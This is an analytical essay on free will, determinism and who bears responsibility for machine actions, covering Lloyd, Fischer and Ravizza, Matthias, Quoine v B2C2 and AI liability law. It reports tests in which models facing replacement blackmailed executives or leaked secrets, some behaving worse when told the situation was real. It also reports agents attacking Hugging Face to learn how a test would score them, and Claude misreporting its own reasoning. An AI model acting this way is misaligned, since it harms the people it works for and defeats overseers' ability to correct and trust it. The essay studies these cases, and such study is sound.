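### No general shortcut to a decision

In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the physicist Seth Lloyd offers a different reason why deciders can't foresee their decisions. He treats a decider as a program that answers yes or no to a question. If the program has no time limit, Turing's result about programs that never stop implies that no method can always predict whether it will reach a decision, or which one. Real deciders have limited time, so Lloyd adds a version in which failing to answer by the deadline counts as "no".

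His proof for this version adapts Turing's. If a general method could always predict a decider's answer within the time the decider has, somebody could build a decider that applies the method to its own description and then gives the opposite answer. So any general method must sometimes take longer than the decider itself.

This proves less than Lloyd sometimes suggests. He writes that a decider can't know her decision in advance without in effect simulating the whole process, but the proof rules out only a method that is quick for every decider and every question. Particular decisions can have shortcuts. For example, someone with a table of noughts and crosses moves can look up what a program will play, even if the program has to search ahead to find the move. Lloyd also measures time in steps rather than seconds, so a faster computer could run the same steps and finish first, as Newcomb's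 predictor might. He accepts that a neuroscientist might one day predict a decision before the person knows what it will be.

Ismael objects that computing time is irrelevant, because even a person who could simulate her decision instantly could look at the result and do something else. This seems to explain why a forecast she has seen can't bind her. But Lloyd's argument also covers forecasts she never sees, so the two arguments are about different limits on prediction.

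Neither result shows that a deterministic machine is free. Ismael thinks the ability to defy a prediction comes closer than Lloyd's argument to the sense in which people are free, but her box with two lights has that ability and nobody would call it free. Lloyd writes that a compatibilist can take his result to justify a central feature of free will, while an incompatibilist can take it to explain an illusion. His "Turing test" therefore tests whether something is likely to believe it has free will. The four questions are whether it makes decisions, whether it does so by a process a computer could simulate, whether it can model its own behaviour, and whether it can predict its own decisions. Anything that can truthfully answer yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe it has free will. A thermostat can't, because it is too simple to model itself, but Lloyd thinks a phone's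 operating system might. He adds that a trivial device could be wired to print the right four answers, and that passing the test would not show consciousness.

Predictability doesn't show that a choice is unreal. For years Lloyd and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He studied the menu at length, felt that anything was possible, and ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. She always knew he would. Her prediction took much less effort than his deliberation, but it didn't make his deliberation useless. If the kitchen had run out of chillies, he would presumably have ordered something else.

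## Who is responsible for what a deterministic machine does?

People are responsible for their choices even when others can predict them. Lloyd's wife knew what he would order for lunch, but he still had to pay for it. Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine acts. If the delivery robot turns left, as its program and map determine, and hits a cyclist, somebody will probably have to pay for the damage, but it is much less clear who is to blame, or whether the robot could be.

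People use the word "responsible" for at least four things:

- Causing harm. A loose roof tile can be responsible for a broken windscreen.
- Choosing an act. The agent compared its options and acted on the comparison.
- Deserving blame. The agent did wrong without an excuse, so other people may fairly condemn it.
- Owing compensation. Somebody has to pay for the damage, whether or not they did anything wrong.

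A person can be responsible for damage in one sense but not in another. During a storm in 1905, the crew of the steamship Reynolds kept her tied to a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, because she would probably have been lost on the open lake. They replaced the ropes as they wore through, and the waves threw the ship against the dock. In 1910 the state's Supreme Court held that the crew had acted prudently but that the ship's owners still had to pay for the damage to the dock. The crew's choice to stay caused the damage, but nobody deserved blame for it. A drunk driver who gets home safely, by contrast, deserves blame even though he has harmed nobody.

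The argument that a deterministic machine can't decide anything therefore addresses only part of the question of responsibility. If it succeeds, the robot made no choice and presumably deserves no blame, but somebody may still owe money to the cyclist it hit. People may owe compensation even if nobody has free will. A sceptic such as the philosopher Derk Pereboom, who thinks that no one deserves blame in the usual sense, can still hold that the shipowners should pay for the dock.

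### What blame requires besides choice

List argues that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. His three conditions for free will concern goals, options and control, and he thinks great apes plausibly meet them. But responsibility also requires moral agency, including the capacity to think in moral terms, which apes largely lack. So a machine could have free will in List's sense without being morally responsible for what it does.

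John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave a more detailed account of responsibility in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), which, unlike List's, doesn't require alternatives. They accept Frankfurt's verdict that Jones is responsible although Black would have forced him, and they explain it by the process that actually produced his decision. Jones controlled what he did if that process would have led to a different decision in response to different reasons. This capacity to recognise reasons and act differently when they differ is called reasons-responsiveness.

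Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard for recognising reasons than for acting on them. The process behind an action must recognise reasons in a pattern that an observer could understand, and some of them must be moral reasons. But it needs to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in only one possible case. Suppose a woman steals a coat, knowing that this is wrong, but would have left it if a guard had been watching. She ignored one good reason, but the same process would have responded to another, so on their view she is responsible. The standard for acting on reasons may be too low. The philosopher Alfred Mele described a man whose fear of going outside keeps him from his daughter's wedding, although he would leave the house if it were on fire. He can respond to one very strong reason, but it seems harsh to blame him for missing the wedding.

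A deterministic machine can be responsive to reasons, because the test compares how the same process would behave in different circumstances. The delivery robot responds to one kind of reason when roadworks on the left road make it turn right. It would also need to respond to moral reasons, and experiments can partly show whether a language model does. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes tests on 16 advanced models that had email access in a fictional company. When the company planned to replace a model or changed its objectives, some models blackmailed executives or leaked secrets, even after being explicitly told not to.

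By Fischer and Ravizza's standard, ignoring an instruction doesn't prove that a model can't respond to reasons, just as the theft doesn't prove that the woman can't. A more troubling result is that some models behaved worse when the researchers told them the situation was real. A real victim gives a stronger moral reason than a fictional one, so a system that responded to moral reasons should have behaved better. These models' good behaviour may instead have been a response to being tested.

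Fischer and Ravizza also require that the process be the agent's own, partly to exclude people whose motives someone else has secretly implanted. In their view, people make a process their own by coming to see themselves as a source of effects in the world and as fair targets for other people's praise and anger. Rehak's complaint that outsiders set an AI system's purposes concerns this requirement. Parents also shape their children's motives, but children usually come to accept responsibility for what they do. A language model can print a sentence accepting responsibility, but Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 shows that such a sentence may be poor evidence of how the model sees itself.

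Companies are partly comparable to machines. List reports Kendy Hess's argument that a company is morally responsible for what it does because it responds to reasons through its own mechanisms, and so isn't a puppet of outside forces. But those mechanisms include people who can understand moral reasons, so her argument doesn't show that a system without such people could be responsible.

### Moral agents that nobody can blame

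Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed a less demanding kind of moral agency in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004). They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules that govern those changes. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They compare such a system to a search-and-rescue dog, which does good without being responsible in the way a person is.

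Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. An artificial agent is accountable if it is the source of good or evil. The appropriate response to a harmful agent is to modify, disconnect or delete it, none of which requires it to have free will or a mind. List finds some common ground with Floridi and Sanders, because they also say that such agents could have acted differently if they had chosen differently. But they reserve free will in the full sense for beings with special internal states, which List's definition doesn't mention.

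Floridi and Sanders's proposal makes it easier to discuss what to do about a harmful system before anyone has settled whether it has a mind. But a system can be accountable in this sense without deserving blame. An engineer would also modify or disconnect a faulty lift, and nobody thinks the lift deserves blame. Floridi and Sanders can accept this, but then they haven't shown that a machine could take over any of the blame that would otherwise fall on people.

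Some philosophers think no machine can deserve blame unless it can feel. Carissa Véliz argues in "Moral Zombies" (2021) that a system that has never felt pain or pleasure can't understand what is wrong with causing pain, however well it follows moral rules. Robert Sparrow argues in "Killer Robots" (2007) that holding an agent responsible means treating it as something we could fairly punish, and that nothing can be punished unless it can suffer.

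Véliz's argument would be weaker if someone could learn why pain matters without feeling it. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they can still learn that it is wrong to hurt others and deserve blame when they do. But they know grief and fear, so their case is little evidence about a machine that feels nothing. Sparrow's argument depends on the purpose of punishment. Retraining a model might be enough if the purpose is to change behaviour, but it is hard to see how retraining could give a wrongdoer what it deserves if the wrongdoer can't mind losing anything. List treats consciousness as separate from free will, so he can accept that an unconscious machine chooses freely and still leave open whether anyone should blame it.

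### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004) that even if a machine can't deserve blame, sometimes its makers don't deserve it either. We hold people responsible for what they control, and control requires them to know enough about what will happen. The maker of an ordinary machine knows what it will do, and an operator who ignores the manual takes over the responsibility. But a machine that learns can change its own behaviour after it leaves the factory. Some machines learn by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how they operate and not a sign of bad workmanship. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over a machine that learns to be responsible for everything it does.

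A deterministic machine can be hard to predict, as Turing's small program on the Manchester computer was. The Law Commission conflates determinism with predictability when it describes older systems with hand-written rules as "more determinative" than trained ones, on the grounds that the same input produces the same output. Horace He and colleagues showed that a trained network whose settings no longer change can also give the same output every time for the same input. Its makers often can't foresee that output because nobody wrote the rules that produce it.

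The main reply to Matthias is that makers and operators are responsible for the risks they take, and they can know about a risk without knowing how it will turn out. A man who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but he is still to blame because he could foresee that kind of harm. Makers may also want a system to do things they can't foresee. The Law Commission gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which once made a move that expert observers thought unwise but that proved successful. A developer who values this kind of surprise can hardly deny responsibility when a surprise causes harm.

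The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom List quotes, thinks we should regard machines of this kind as collaborating with the people who start, supervise and manage them, not as acting independently. This view fits a self-driving car that waits for instructions better than it fits List's imaginary drone, which guards a coastline for a long time and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance.

The reply does not cover every case. If a developer tests a robot thoroughly and has good reason to release it, but it then injures somebody in a way that no reasonable person would have expected, nobody deserves blame for the injury. Matthias is right about that case, but such cases can also arise without learning machines. If a healthy driver has an unforeseeable heart attack and hits a pedestrian, nobody deserves blame for that either. Learning machines may make such cases more common and harder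 to tell from cases in which somebody was careless. Several companies can also be involved, with one training a general model, another adapting it and another building it into a product.

People may look for someone to blame even when nobody deserves it. In "It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine" (2024), the psychologist Minjoo Joo showed participants real cases of wrongdoing that involved AI, such as software that attached racist labels to photographs, and asked how much blame belonged to the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. In some versions Joo gave the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. Participants who saw the AI as having a more human-like mind blamed it more.

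Whether the company received less blame depended on how Joo asked the question. When participants had to divide the blame between the parties, those who gave more to the AI gave less to the company, but when they rated each party separately, the company's blame did not fall. The separate ratings are probably a better guide to what participants thought, because blame doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. Two burglars who plan a break-in together, for example, are not each half as guilty as one who plans it alone. But a court or a newspaper that asks whose fault something was may lead people to divide the blame, and then a company could benefit from giving its product a personality.

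### Ten bitcoin for one ether

Courts have had to decide what a program's owner knew when the program acted without anyone watching. The best-known example is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). The case was about contracts between trading programs, not blame for an injury, but the decision depended on one of the programs being deterministic.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. It also placed about 98 per cent of the orders that kept its own market active, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. B2C2 traded there with software that its director, Maxime Boonen, had written almost entirely himself. The software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. If there were too few, it would start from a "deep price" that Boonen had set at 10 bitcoin for one ether. The going rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

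The trades came about as follows:

1. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its pricing program, which lost access to the other exchanges and stopped placing orders. A setting that should have produced a warning was off.
2. Over the next six days, traders used up the remaining orders.
3. On 19 April, Quoine's system used the few orders that were left to value the accounts of two customers who had borrowed ether. It wrongly calculated that they might be unable to repay their loans.
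4. The system automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
5. B2C2's software, which no longer had enough orders to work from, was by then offering ether at the deep price. The two programs made 13 trades at 10 bitcoin or very slightly less.

B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, which was worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the usual rate. One of the customers had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued because completed orders were irreversible under Quoine's terms.

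Quoine argued that the trades were made by mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. A court may also set a contract aside if the other side did not know of the mistake but should have, and behaved unconscionably. Neither rule is easy to apply when the two sides' programs make the contract and neither side is aware of it at the time.

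Four of the five judges held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. They called B2C2's software deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, and said it could not develop its own responses. Since it could only do what Boonen had programmed it to do, they worked backwards from the trades to his state of mind. They asked whether, when he set the deep price, he knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept it, and whether he meant to exploit that mistake. They also considered anything he learned between writing the program and the trades, since someone who discovers an error and leaves the program running can exploit it too.

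The trial judge found that Boonen set the price mainly to keep the software working and to protect his company if something unexpected happened. Boonen had first used a much higher number and reduced it twice. He had never considered how the exchange treated customers with loans. The majority accepted these findings, so the defence failed.

It also failed because the majority thought that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. They relied on an English case of 1871, in which a racehorse trainer bought oats that he wrongly believed were old. A buyer who makes that mistake has still agreed to buy the oats, unless the seller knows that the buyer thinks old oats are part of the bargain. Quoine therefore lost the contract claim, although the court rejected B2C2's separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for it.

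Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, agreed that the programs had made no mistake about the terms. But he thought the court should ask what any reasonable trader would have concluded on learning what had happened. The answer was easy, because at 6.15 the next morning Boonen had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance pointed out that the majority's question was almost impossible to answer in Quoine's favour, because Boonen would have had to foresee this particular error or believe that every possible trade at his price would result from one. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote, and he did not think people who use them have agreed to accept the results of an obvious malfunction.

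The majority called a similar test proposed by Quoine wholly artificial, because the parties had chosen a way of trading that gave nobody a last look at the price. This is a fair point about risk, since traders need to know that a completed trade will stand. But it is also artificial to ask what a programmer knew about a future mistake when he wrote the code months earlier. Mance's test seems closer to the purpose of the law of mistake, which is to stop people from keeping a benefit that they know the other side never meant to give them.

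### When nobody wrote the rule

The trial judge in the same case limited his reasoning to deterministic programs. He expected the law to develop for a computer that could be said to "have a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines whose state of mind should count when a non-deterministic system makes a contract and no person is involved at the time.

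Whether a machine is deterministic probably shouldn't decide who is responsible for what it does. If Boonen had told his software to pick a random deep price between 9 and 11 bitcoin, it would no longer have been deterministic in the court's sense, but his reasons for choosing that range would have mattered just as much. If B2C2 had instead used a trained network with fixed settings, and it had learned to ask for 10 bitcoin whenever orders ran low, it might have given the same answer every time. But nobody would have decided on that price, so a court would have had no programmer's reasons to examine. The majority said that the software repeated its outputs and that it couldn't develop its own responses. Both were true of Boonen's program, but a trained network can repeat its outputs even if it has developed its own responses, and it was the program's inability to develop its own that connected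 its prices to Boonen.

Part of the majority's approach still works for the network. A court could ask what its trainers rewarded, what they found in testing, and what its operators learned while it was running. The Singapore Court of Appeal also said that programmers need not be prophets, and that knowing about a type of mistake can be enough. A company that saw in testing that its network made most of its money from other people's faults would have that knowledge.

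The case is harder when only the network has the information. Just as Claude had an internal state for Texas, a trading network might have one that tracks whether the other side is malfunctioning, without anyone at the company knowing. If only people's knowledge counts in law, the company keeps the money and has a reason not to look inside its network. Writing about the first judgment, the commentators Low and Mik had already warned that companies must not escape the law of mistake altogether by trading through algorithms. Mance's test avoids the problem because it depends on what a reasonable trader would think of the trade, not on what the program or its makers knew.

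Investigators already describe the motives of trained systems. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from Redwood Research and the AI evaluation organisation METR, investigated the agents at OpenAI for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how a test would score them, not to steal its answers. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators describes the subject of the inquiry as the agents' "behavior and motivations".

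Dennett and List discuss this kind of explanation, which can be correct without implying that the agents deserve blame. Only people and companies have had to answer for the attack. Axios reported in September 2026 that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI. The agents' motives still matter to such an inquiry because they affect what the company should have expected. If a developer knows that its training rewards high scores, an agent that goes to great lengths to learn about the scoring is not a complete surprise.

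### Autonomy as a defence

In negligence law, another person's free and deliberate act can break the connection between a defendant's conduct and the harm that followed. If a man lends his neighbour a ladder and the neighbour unexpectedly uses it for a burglary, the burglar is liable and the lender normally isn't. A company could argue that its AI system is likewise an independent agent that made its own decision, so the company isn't liable. If a court accepted this argument, the victim would have nobody to sue, because the system has no money and no standing in court.

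California law does not allow defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system to argue that the system autonomously caused the harm alleged by the person suing. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46* from 1 January 2026. An analysis for the Legislature gives the examples of a system that misdiagnoses a patient and one that produces defamatory statements.

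Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and other parties' share of the fault, so the section doesn't make a company liable whenever its system does harm. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow but targeted, and connects it with a 1979 IBM remark that a computer can never be held accountable.

A developer may therefore still be able to use a form of Matthias's argument. It can't say that the robot made its own decision to turn left, but it may be able to say that nobody could have foreseen that a well-tested robot would turn left there. The law is right to treat these claims differently. The first is about what the machine is, so any developer could make it, however careless. The second is about what the developer could have known, so a court can test it against the developer's records. The new section also has the advantage that a court doesn't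 need to settle whether the system really acted autonomously. The defence that the robot made its own decision would fail whether List is right about free will in machines or Rehak is right that they are only tools.

### Paying without blaming

English law has no equivalent of the California section, but its position is similar. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a statement on harm caused by AI from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality in English law, so an AI system can't be legally responsible, but people and businesses can be liable in a range of situations.

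The Law Commission is less confident that the existing rules will always identify someone who is liable. Its 2025 paper proposes no reforms, but it warns of liability gaps, which it defines, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, as situations where "no natural or legal person is liable" for what an AI system does. These gaps concern whether a victim can recover anything, whereas Matthias's concerns whether anyone deserves blame. Many legal claims require proof that somebody knew or intended something, which can be hard to establish even when one man wrote the program, as the trades on Quoine's exchange show. Uncertainty about liability can also make insurance difficult to buy, which leaves victims to bear the loss or the government to help them.

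Legislators can close a gap in compensation by making somebody pay regardless of who is to blame. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive does this for defective products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after it is sold. So a manufacturer can't escape liability merely by pointing out that the machine learned the harmful behaviour later.

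The Law Commission also raises the option of giving some AI systems legal personality, which it calls potentially radical. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* lists among the reasons that it could fill gaps in liability and that it could encourage innovation by separating developers from the liability of their systems. The Law Commission says current systems may not be advanced enough to justify the change, but thinks the question may need discussion now.

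Legal personality doesn't require a mind, since companies have it, so granting it to a robot would not settle whether the robot chooses or deserves blame. A company can pay damages because it owns things, but a robot could pay a victim only if the law gave it assets or required someone to insure it. The law could instead require the robot's owner to insure it, without making the robot a person. If personality protected developers from claims, as one argument for it assumes, a developer could say that the robot was the one to sue, which would bring back much of what California has just abolished. The cyclist would then recover only as much as the robot had.
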